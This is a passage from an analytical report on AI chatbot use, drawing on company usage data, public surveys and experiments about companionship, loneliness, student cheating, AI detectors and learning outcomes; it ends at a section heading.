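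People use AI for engineering work outside their own field more than for design work. According to OpenAI, engineering tasks made up 7.4% of messages from workers in other fields, against 1.7% for design tasks. Designers sent 35.2% of their messages about another occupation's work, compared with 18.5% for engineers. This fits the idea that AI helps people most where a lack of technical skill used to stop them.

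In September OpenAI followed up with a study of whether workers keep using AI for tasks outside their usual work, summarised in *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives the details. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million work messages from American users between April and July 2026, and tracked about 6,200 workers over those months. Outside tasks that a worker had already tried made up 13.1% of the group's AI work activity in April, 20.5% in May, 24.0% in June and 25.9% in July.

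Some of the near doubling comes from the method. If the records begin in April, few tasks can count as "already tried" that month, and more will count each month after that even if habits don't change. The monthly gains shrank from 7.4 points to 3.5 and then to 1.9, as one would expect if a record were filling up.

A second comparison in the study avoids this problem. Workers who did a given outside task with AI in one month had a 23.6% chance of doing it again the next month, against 8.4% for similar workers who had not. Some people seem to add new tasks to their jobs, though about three quarters of those who tried one did not repeat it the next month.

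When workers asked for help outside their own field, their prompts were also 20 characters shorter on average and more often included examples and background. The researchers call this borrowing expertise, and 财联社 describes the users as wanting the job done rather than a lesson in how to do it. These users are creating with someone else's skill, as the hopeful view predicts, but they are also avoiding learning, which is what worries sceptics.

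None of this shows that AI caused people to take on work outside their own occupations. The study has no data on the same workers before they had ChatGPT, and someone who does the marketing at a six-person firm may always have repaired the website too.

### What outsiders find in ChatGPT conversations

Every figure so far in this section, apart from the survey by Bick and colleagues, comes from a company that sells the product. Outsiders can get conversations mainly by using public collections or by asking people to share their chat histories.

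The public collections are large and convenient, but they don't represent ordinary users. WildChat's technical lean is unsurprising because people had to find its free chatbot on a site popular with programmers. ShareChat gathers conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users made public through share links. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses both collections, but treats ShareChat as evidence only about conversations that people chose to publish. That selection is a serious flaw for studying creative use, since people are more likely to share a funny poem than a question about a rash.

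Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 American adults between July 2025 and June 2026, or about one conversation per person per week. A language model classified each conversation by its main subject, chosen from a list of 28, based on the user's messages.

This is an opt-in panel, so it includes only people willing to let researchers see their chats. People with something to hide, or whose employer forbids sharing chats, have good reason not to join. Suppose that 10% of all users rely on ChatGPT mainly to cheat, and that they are half as likely to join as everyone else. They would make up about 5% of the panel, and recruiting another million people in the same way would not correct the error. Members may also hold back because they know researchers are watching. The absence of people who chose not to join distorts trends within the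 panel less than overall levels, because the same kind of person is missing throughout the year.

Health is the largest subject, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of both work and image making. Work is one of 28 subjects here, so it is a much narrower category than OpenAI's work label. Image making ranks below health, so its share must be under 10.2%, which is consistent with OpenAI's records, where images and other media account for 8.8% of messages. Image making is common in both sets of records but far from the main use.

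Health conversations are mostly consumption by the definitions used here. Users ask a question in four in five of them, and ask ChatGPT to write or produce something in 6%. The conversations are also unevenly spread across users. Only 49% of the panel had any conversation that touched on health during the year, so the people who brought it up as their main subject must have done so about 11 times each on average. Heavy use by a minority evidently occurs in asking as well as making.

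The size of a category depends a good deal on how it is defined. Rutgers University also reports that 22% of conversations are "about health" when the label includes emotional support and conversations where health is not the main subject. Emotional support makes up a fifth of that broader group, or about 4% of all conversations. OpenAI's narrower labels for relationships, role play and small talk also came to under 5%. The outside data are therefore consistent with OpenAI's finding that companionship is a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, at least among people willing to share their conversations.

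Questions about schoolwork rise in late August, dip at Thanksgiving, halve over the winter break and decline in summer. This supports Anthropic's view that holidays can greatly change the coursework share within a few weeks. It also means that measurements of student use will be much lower in July than in October.

The panel's most worrying result is that people rarely question ChatGPT's answers about politics. About 7.8% of conversations involve politics, government or law, and 19% of political conversations contain any reaction to what ChatGPT wrote. Only 0.22% of these political conversations include a request for evidence, and in only 0.36% does the user mention an outside source. In 80% of the cases where people dispute an answer, they mostly repeat a view they already held.

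The records can't capture someone who opens a newspaper's website in another tab, so people must check more often than these figures suggest. Unlike the 43% of conversations about society at large, the 53% about the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation also have an outside check, because a tax office will reject a wrong form even if the user never asked ChatGPT for a source.

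## What surveys of the public add: who uses chatbots, and for what outside work and school

Company records leave out people who don't use chatbots, and most of the published percentages are shares of messages rather than of people. Surveys of the general public can show how many people use chatbots, who they are, and how many have ever tried a particular use.

### Half of American adults use chatbots

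In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About half of these users, or 24% of all adults, use one at least once a day. In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had used a chatbot. The older question also counted people who had tried one and stopped, so the number of current users has probably grown by more than these figures suggest.

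Pew recruits its panel by post from a random sample of home addresses and interviews some members by telephone, so it can reach people who rarely go online. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, the response rate was 3%. Pew corrects for this by weighting the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other traits.

| Group | Share who use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% |
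| Ages 30–49 | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |

Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%), though more men use them daily (27% against 20%). Gottfried and colleagues publish no breakdown by education. Income is an indirect clue to how use varies with education, since graduates tend to earn more. Chatterji and colleagues also found more work use of ChatGPT among educated people in well-paid professions.

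Two thirds of the 51% who don't use chatbots thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Pew offered them five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and 60% called lack of interest a major one. Worry about personal information came next (54%), followed by distrust of the answers (45%). Only 29% said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. These answers weaken the idea that better access would lead many of them to create things with AI, although Pew did not ask about cost.

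Some of these people use AI without a chatbot. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults read them but don't use chatbots. Reading a summary is consumption, and studies that cover only chatbots don't count it.

### Searching, passing the time and getting news

Pew Research Center's full results, in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), give each use as a share of both all adults and chatbot users.

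| Use | All adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

Searching for information is by far the most common use of chatbots. It is well ahead even of work, for which 63% of users with paid jobs use them.

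News is a minor use in other countries too, but it is growing. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, surveyed the public in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Reuters Institute, which published the report, says the share who get news from AI doubled in a year, from 3% to 6%. Its 2026 survey of a wider set of countries found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%. Only 4% of these users regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, so most seem to rely on the chatbot's version alone.

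The broadest survey of young people, run by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital between May and August 2026, covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. When they are online, 72% spend time scrolling through short videos and similar posts, so AI is not yet their main pastime.

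The Gallup figures are less reliable than Pew's. In 14 of the 16 countries, the researchers used online samples that were not randomly drawn (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*, 2026). The time of year may also have affected the results. Only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom said they used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. American students were on holiday for most of the survey period, and Rutgers University's panel shows that questions about schoolwork decline in summer. But Italian schools were also closed for most of that period, and about 35% of young Italians used AI daily.

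Many children start using chatbots well before the official minimum age of 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, as had more than a third of nine-year-olds.

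### How many people have made something

Nearly half of American chatbot users told Pew they create or edit images or videos with one, while images and other media make up about 9% of ChatGPT messages. Both figures can be right if many people make pictures only occasionally. They also measure slightly different things, because Pew's question includes editing, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo.

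The share who use AI to create things is higher among children. In a separate Common Sense Media survey in March 2026, 1,204 young people aged 9 to 17, invited through their parents, filled in an online questionnaire (SSRS, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens, 2026*, 2026). Hews (2026) reports in *The New Homework Helper, Counselor And Friend?* that 86% used or interacted with AI. Of these, 75% had used it to create images, videos, stories, music or apps, which is about 65% of all children that age. By comparison, only 24% of American adults make images or videos with a chatbot. Children probably do experiment more, but their survey also counted many more kinds of creation.

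More of the young AI users had used it for entertainment (89%) and schoolwork (85%) than for making things. But a majority of the children and about half of the adult users have made or altered something with AI at least once, which is hard to reconcile with the view that most people only consume.

The surveys are much weaker on whether this amounts to a hobby. Pew did not ask how often people make pictures or whether they made any before they had AI, so its results don't distinguish a retired art teacher who has switched from watercolours to a chatbot from someone who has never drawn anything. The second person matters more to the hopeful view, but the survey doesn't show how many such people there are. Common Sense Media's 75% has a similar problem, since it counts a child who once asked for a picture together with one who builds a new game every week.

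Pew asked users how chatbots affect their creativity. 43% said chatbots help it at least a little, 22% said they hurt it and 35% saw no effect. Users were far more positive about productivity, which 61% said chatbots help and 9% said they hurt. Young adults were the most divided about creativity: 25% of all adults under 30 said chatbots help theirs and 20% said they hurt it. People are not always good judges of their own creativity, but if AI had made creative work possible for a generation that lacked the skills for it, one would expect young adults to be more enthusiastic.

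### How a third of young people can fit into 2% of messages

Survey estimates of the share of people who turn to chatbots for company range from 4% to nearly half, largely because their questions differ. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University asked American internet users about social interactions with chatbots, while YouGov asked people in Australia about sharing personal thoughts or feelings with them. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports the results of a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, which the polling company Ipsos BVA conducted for France's privacy regulator, CNIL, and an insurer.

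| Survey | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | American adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | American adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| YouGov | Australians | Sharing personal thoughts or feelings | 15% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | American adults online | Social interactions | 27% |
| Gallup, in Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |
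| Ipsos BVA, in Reuters | Ages 11–25, four European countries | Discussing intimate or personal matters | nearly half |

A student who once asked ChatGPT how to apologise to her flatmate could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the last. Age matters too, since the two highest figures come from the youngest groups. In the European survey, 68% found it easy to talk about their mental health or private problems with friends, 61% with their parents, 51% with a chatbot and 37% with psychologists.

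In OpenAI's records, relationships, personal reflection and role play together make up slightly more than 2% of messages. This is compatible with Gallup's 33%. If a third of users have tried a chatbot as a companion and 6% of their messages are for companionship, then companionship makes up 2% of all messages, assuming they send as many messages on average as other users.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on both survey answers and collected conversations from the same 625 Americans, who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 80% said they had used AI for social purposes at some point, but only 3.2% of the conversations were about relationships and personal reflection.

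The records miss some companionship because they exclude minors and specialised companion apps such as Character.AI, which 3% of American adults use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ones like ChatGPT. OpenAI's software would also file a lonely man's nightly conversations about football under sport, even if he thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

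### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Common Sense Media found a similar link between heavy use and loneliness at ages 9 to 17. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may take up time that people would otherwise spend with friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A survey that questions people only once would find the same link in each case, and both organizations acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

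National trends don't settle the question either. The share of Australians who felt lonely fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, according to YouGov, while Australians were confiding in chatbots more.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) sums up the result as showing that talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier. Following the same people over time can show whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first, and the researchers also tracked major events in people's lives. But something they did not record could still have caused both changes.

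Experiments can rule out such causes. Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice), making nine groups. On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The researchers point out that, because every group used a chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain either change.

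People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for how lonely they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so this finding has the same weakness as the surveys.

The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence, and they show only small differences. At equal levels of daily use, people with either voice version were a little less lonely than people who typed, and those given personal topics were a little lonelier than those with a free choice. The differences were 0.03 or 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because people with a voice version chatted for about 6 minutes a day and people who typed for 4.4. Holding time equal therefore compares fairly heavy text users with ordinary voice users.

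The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Chatbots may well relieve loneliness for a short time. In a week-long experiment, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely right after each daily session with a companion chatbot. On four of the seven days they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. Chatbots could still do harm over a longer period if people who feel better after a chat are less inclined to call a friend.

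Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned their 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 AI services with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. That group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, its members were still less lonely than those in the one-day group. Their general mood and the time they spent working did not change measurably.

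Of these people, 84% said they used AI most often for productivity, so most had not been using it for company. Some said that during the ban they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead. Asking a chatbot for information, the most common use in Pew's survey, may therefore replace a little human contact even when people aren't looking for company.

The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in. More of the one-day group dropped out before the end (26% against 14%), which could also have distorted the comparison. Zhao and colleagues did not find that the heaviest users benefited most from stopping, though they should have if heavy use were the main cause of loneliness. This suggests that the link between heavy use and loneliness in the earlier trial was partly due to which people chose to chat for longer. People who had started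 using ChatGPT earliest did benefit more, perhaps because they had lost the habit of asking other people.

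## How much students cheat with AI: surveys, misconduct cases and undetected work

Reports of AI cheating often group using AI against the rules, which is always misconduct, with three things that are not always misconduct: using AI to study, using it on graded work, and handing in AI text unchanged.

The most detailed figures are for British undergraduates. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 of them for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a larger survey from Edinburgh Napier University, which covered more than 6,000 students at seven universities. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used older data, from August 2024, but took the most care to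 get honest answers about cheating.

| What students report | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for their studies | 68% | Times Higher Education |
| Ever using generative AI for assessed work | 94% | Stephenson and Armstrong |
| Using AI to cheat in the past year | 9% when asked directly, about 22% when asked indirectly | Newton |
| Ever including AI text directly in assessed work | 12% | Stephenson and Armstrong |

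The top two rows can't both be right, because nobody can use AI for assessed work without using it for their studies. The wording explains some of the gap, since the 94% includes anyone who has ever had AI search the internet for an essay, and some of those people might still say they don't use AI for their studies. The samples also differ, and students who answer online polls may be keener on technology than most. The true share is probably between the two figures.

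Many of the 94% will not have broken any rules. The most common uses were having AI explain a concept (61%) and summarise an article (49%). Some courses now encourage or require students to use AI.

The 12% who included AI text directly are closer to what people usually mean by cheating. That share was 3% in the 2024 edition of the survey and 8% in 2025. News coverage of the 2025 edition, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), often gave 18%, but the new report lists that as the 2025 figure for students who first edited the AI text with a digital tool. In the summer of 2025, YouGov polled 1,027 students and found that one in seven, a share similar to the 12%, had submitted work that AI had partly or entirely produced, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025).

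The rise from 3% to 12% may overstate how much habits changed, because students reported what they had ever done. Those in the 2024 edition had been able to use ChatGPT for little more than a year, while most final-year students in December 2025 had been able to use it throughout their degree.

The share of students who consider it acceptable to include AI text directly has also risen, from 3% to 6% and then to 15%, and now exceeds the 12% who have done it. Students' approval doesn't change the rules, but some of the 12% may have had permission, and others may have wrongly assumed they did.

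In the Edinburgh Napier survey, 67% of AI users said they wouldn't use AI on an assessment if told not to. The other third, about 22% of all students, did not rule it out. But only 5.2% of habitual users said they used AI "most of the time" or "always" even when they knew it was forbidden.

### American teenagers, before and after ChatGPT

There is less evidence on how many American teenagers cheat. The main recent survey, by the Pew Research Center (2026), covered 1,458 teenagers and their parents in September and October 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*). It found that 54% of the teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Broken down by amount, 10% do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% do some of it, 23% a little and 45% none (California School Boards Association, *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework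 help, survey finds*).

Pew did not ask these teenagers whether a chatbot had written their essays, as The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out. The 10% who rely on chatbots for most of their work are the most likely to be cheating on a large scale, but some of them may be using chatbots to study, for example by having ChatGPT test them on every chapter.

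When Pew asked students how common AI cheating was at their school, nearly 60% said students did it very or somewhat often. This is a poor guide to how many students cheat. If 30 students in a school of 1,000 have ChatGPT do their homework every week, and everyone knows it, all 1,000 could truthfully say that cheating happens often, although only 3% do it.

Cheating was already common before chatbots. In surveys by Stanford researchers over many years, 60% to 70% of American high-school students admitted to cheating in some way in the previous month. In *Cheating in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues compared answers from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who admitted cheating stayed about the same or fell slightly.

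That result suggests that ChatGPT did not quickly turn honest pupils into cheats, but the later answers date from 2023, when many pupils had barely tried it. The Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots by the autumn of 2025.

The measure also misses changes in how much each pupil cheats. A pupil who copied one worksheet a month in 2022 and now has ChatGPT write everything he hands in counts once in both years. So does a pupil who used to copy from a friend and now copies from a chatbot, a switch that may be common. The share of pupils who cheat could therefore stay stable even if the amount of schoolwork pupils don't do themselves rose a lot.

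### Asking about cheating without asking for a confession

To get around dishonest answers, researchers can use a list experiment, which lets people report something embarrassing without revealing it to anyone.

Newton recruited undergraduates in their second year or above through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. One group read six harmless statements, such as that they wore glasses for reading, and reported only how many were true of them. A second group did the same with a seventh statement added, that they had used AI tools to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months. Nobody could tell from a student's total whether they had counted the seventh statement.

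Because students received their lists at random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both groups' averages. If the first group averaged 2.50 true statements and the second 2.72, the extra 0.22 would mean that 22% of the second group had cheated. The actual estimate was 21.9%. When Newton asked the first group directly, only 8.9% said they had used AI to cheat.

The indirect estimate is imprecise because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. Its standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9%, which is almost the same as the direct answer, to 35%. But Nguyen and Goto found nearly the same gap in an earlier experiment, *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (2024), which surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. Newton cites their results as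 9.6% admitting to cheating when asked directly and 23.7% when asked indirectly. The similar results make it likely that many students hide their cheating and that the direct figures are less than half the true rate.

The question behind the 12% figure asks whether students have included AI text directly in their work and doesn't call it cheating. Students therefore have less reason to lie, so more than doubling every survey figure isn't necessarily justified.

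The list experiment also can't correct for confusion about what counts as cheating. Newton asked students to describe how they had used AI to cheat, and 44 of the comments were mainly about planning an essay or getting started, while 29 were about having AI write most of it. One student wrote "Write my stuff lmao". A dyslexic student had AI turn research notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and called this cheating. Another student had ChatGPT write an essay plan and decide how long to spend on each part, and said this wasn't cheating.

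About 85% of the students in the study said they knew their university's rules on AI, yet 9.4% of those asked directly didn't know whether what they had done was cheating. Programming students seem just as unsure. More than a quarter of those in the pilot study *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) admitted to cheating with AI-generated code, but most of them used AI to fix bugs, perhaps in programs they had mostly written themselves.

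The 22% is therefore an estimate of how many students believe they cheated. It includes some who broke no rule and leaves out others who broke one without knowing it. The figure may have risen since August 2024, given that more students now include AI text in their work.

### Why universities record so few cases

Universities catch far fewer students than this. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) gives figures from freedom-of-information requests to the 24 research universities of the Russell Group.

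| University | Suspected AI cases, 2022–23 | Suspected AI cases, 2023–24 | Penalties, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 36 | 130 | 78, with some cases still open |
| Sheffield | 6 | 92 | 79 |
| Queen Mary, London | 10 | 89 | 89 |
| Queen's, Belfast | 0 | 0 | none |

The steep rise came in the first full academic year after ChatGPT's release, when staff were also learning to look for AI text, so it doesn't show how fast cheating grew. Belfast's figure of zero is hard to believe for a large university.

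The Boar (2025), a student newspaper, found that universities with such records had investigated an average of 74 students and punished 51, out of more than 20,000 undergraduates each. When Newton asked students directly, 8.9% admitted cheating. At that rate, almost 1,800 of 20,000 students would have cheated, or about 35 for every student punished. The indirect estimate gives about 86 for every student punished. Some of those students only used ChatGPT to plan an essay, which few universities would punish, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

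Poor records account for some of it. Southampton told Times Higher Education that it does not identify which proven cases involve AI, and Cardiff and Warwick leave cases to departments or schools. The University of East Anglia says in *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* that it puts plagiarism, collusion and bought essays in one category, so someone would have to read the case files to find those involving AI.

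Markers also missed most AI work when researchers at the University of Reading tested their own institution. Peter Scarfe and colleagues invented students and submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to take-home exams in five psychology modules (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to spot 94% of the AI submissions. On average, those submissions scored about half a grade band higher than real students' work.

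At that rate, markers miss about 16 AI submissions for every one they notice. The test covered one degree at one university, and markers may have become more alert since. But chatbots now write better, and a real student can edit the text to sound more like her own.

The Reading result fits the number of recorded cases fairly well. If 12% of 20,000 undergraduates include AI text in their work and markers notice 6% of them, a university would catch 144 students. The universities in The Boar's count investigated about half that many. The calculation is rough, since the 12% covers a student's whole time at university and some of those students had permission. But it suggests that we would expect a few dozen cases a year even if more than a tenth of students hand in AI text.

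Noticing AI text is also easier than proving who wrote it. Des Fitzgerald, a professor at University College Cork, told Times Higher Education that AI misconduct is "generally not at all provable, even where somewhat detectable". A marker who suspects a student may therefore not pursue it. Even so, Durham, King's College London, Leeds and Queen Mary confirmed to The Boar that they had expelled undergraduates for misusing AI.

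### Why a good detector still accuses honest students

AI detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, so they could help catch what markers miss. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 10% of them. The detector catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

| | AI essays | Honest essays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 18 | 98 |
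| Not flagged | 20 | 882 | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 students the university would accuse, 18 (about 18%) would be innocent. The share is this high, even though the detector wrongly flags only 2% of honest essays, because there are nine times as many honest essays as AI ones.

The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common AI essays are. If *p* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *c* the share of these that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest essays it flags, then the share of accusations that are false is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]. With the same detector, about 55% of accusations would be false if AI wrote 2% of the essays, and about 6% if it wrote 30%. A university therefore needs some idea of how much its students cheat before it can judge how far to trust an accusation.

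The errors also add up over a degree. If each honest essay carries an independent 2% risk of a false flag, a student who writes ten a year has an 18% chance of at least one false flag that year. In practice, a detector probably tends to misjudge the same styles of writing. If so, fewer students would face false accusations, but those who did would face several, which a misconduct panel could easily mistake for a habit of cheating.

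Newton's review of earlier research describes existing AI detectors as largely accurate but easy to get around, and notes that nobody can independently check their results. Detectors are therefore more likely to catch students who paste in AI text unchanged than those who disguise it.

Some honest students worry that a detector will flag work they wrote without AI. One respondent to Stephenson and Armstrong's survey described this as a "constant worry", and another avoided certain words in essays because of it. Fear of being accused of cheating made 42% of students less likely to use AI for their studies, down from 53% the year before.

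### Why chat records can't settle it

Chat records don't depend on students' honesty, but the timing of requests doesn't distinguish cheating from honest study. Requests about schoolwork drop in the holidays both in Rutgers University's panel and on Claude, as they would whether students were cheating or revising for exams.

Anthropic's 2025 education report examined how students divided the work with Claude. It covered about 575,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. In 47% of them, students sought an answer or a finished piece of content with little back-and-forth. Some of these requests look like cheating, such as those to rewrite a text so that plagiarism software would not detect it. Others were for study guides or explanations of a concept.

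The 47% is not a cheating rate, because a student who pastes in a multiple-choice question and asks for the answer could be sitting an online exam or checking a practice paper. The other 53% may also include cheating. Someone who works with Claude for two hours to improve an essay, paragraph by paragraph, is cheating if her course requires her to write alone. Whether she learns anything in that time is a separate question, which only experiments can answer well.

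### The slow return to supervised exams

The surest way to keep AI out of an assessment is to watch students while they do it, but British universities initially did little of this. Newton's students reported that written coursework made up an average of 52% of their assessment in the year to August 2024, and unsupervised online exams another 28%. If they didn't count the same work twice, about four fifths of an average student's assessment was open to AI cheating.

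Many universities moved exams online during the pandemic and kept them there. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises a later paper by Newton for the think tank Policy Exchange in *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026). Freedom-of-information requests to British universities in 2024 showed that 78% set remote online exams and only 10% supervised them, for example by having students turn on their cameras. About 70% planned to continue with online assessment. Newton wants universities to stop unsupervised online exams at once and make in-person supervision the norm.

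Assessment has changed since then. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 65% of students agreed that it had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier. Some universities have returned to in-person exams. Others set some tasks that forbid AI and some that require it, which at least makes the rules clearer. A few students complained that their exams had become harder.

Universities are also changing how they investigate suspected cheating. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of misconduct procedures at all 140 British universities, found that universities increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions of guilt. This way, panels don't have to trust an AI detector, and a student's inability to explain her own essay is stronger evidence. But a nervous student may also do badly when questioned. Wonkhe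 also found fewer safeguards for students than their unions might expect.

Ian Bauckham, the head of England's exams regulator Ofqual, warned in November 2026 that pupils who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A-level, as Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reports.

The student surveys show little sign so far that these changes have reduced cheating. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, more students reported changes to assessment, but the share who had ever included AI text in their work rose from 8% to 12%. Because that share counts anyone who has ever done so, it changes slowly and could miss a recent improvement. AI is much harder to use in a supervised exam, but replacing every essay and project with exams would change which skills a degree tests.

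## What controlled experiments show about learning with a chatbot

Whether students follow the rules about AI doesn't show how much they learn. To find out how a chatbot affects learning, researchers randomly assign students to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in ability and motivation at the start. The unaided test is equally important, because a score earned with a chatbot's help reflects what the chatbot can do as well as what the student has learned.

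Researchers usually report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments, which tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, then pupils worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam question closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

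The researchers varied only what the classes used for practice. Some classes had their notes and textbooks, while others had GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT that was built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

The averages below come from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The figure in each of the two chatbot rows is the average for the classes without AI plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

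| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint-giving chatbot more than doubled practice scores, yet its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had only their books. Practice scores were therefore a very poor guide to who had learned the most.

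The 17% loss is relative to a low score, so it amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, the loss was 3.5 points. The test covered material that pupils had practised minutes earlier, so the result doesn't mean that they became 17% worse at maths.

Copying seems to be the main reason for the loss. Pupils often opened with some version of "What is the answer?", and GPT Base answered that question correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. Pupils did not do especially badly on the exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong, which suggests that its mistakes had not taught them wrong methods. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered pupils' scores about as much as its errors of logic, although pupils who read the solutions should have caught more of the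 arithmetic slips. Today's chatbots rarely get school maths wrong, so copying now gets pupils more right answers.

Pupils misjudged their own progress. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the one that gave hints overestimated how well they had done. This is a reason to give less weight to the answers of Claude users in Anthropic's survey who handed over whole tasks and still said they were learning more.

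### Trials that found gains

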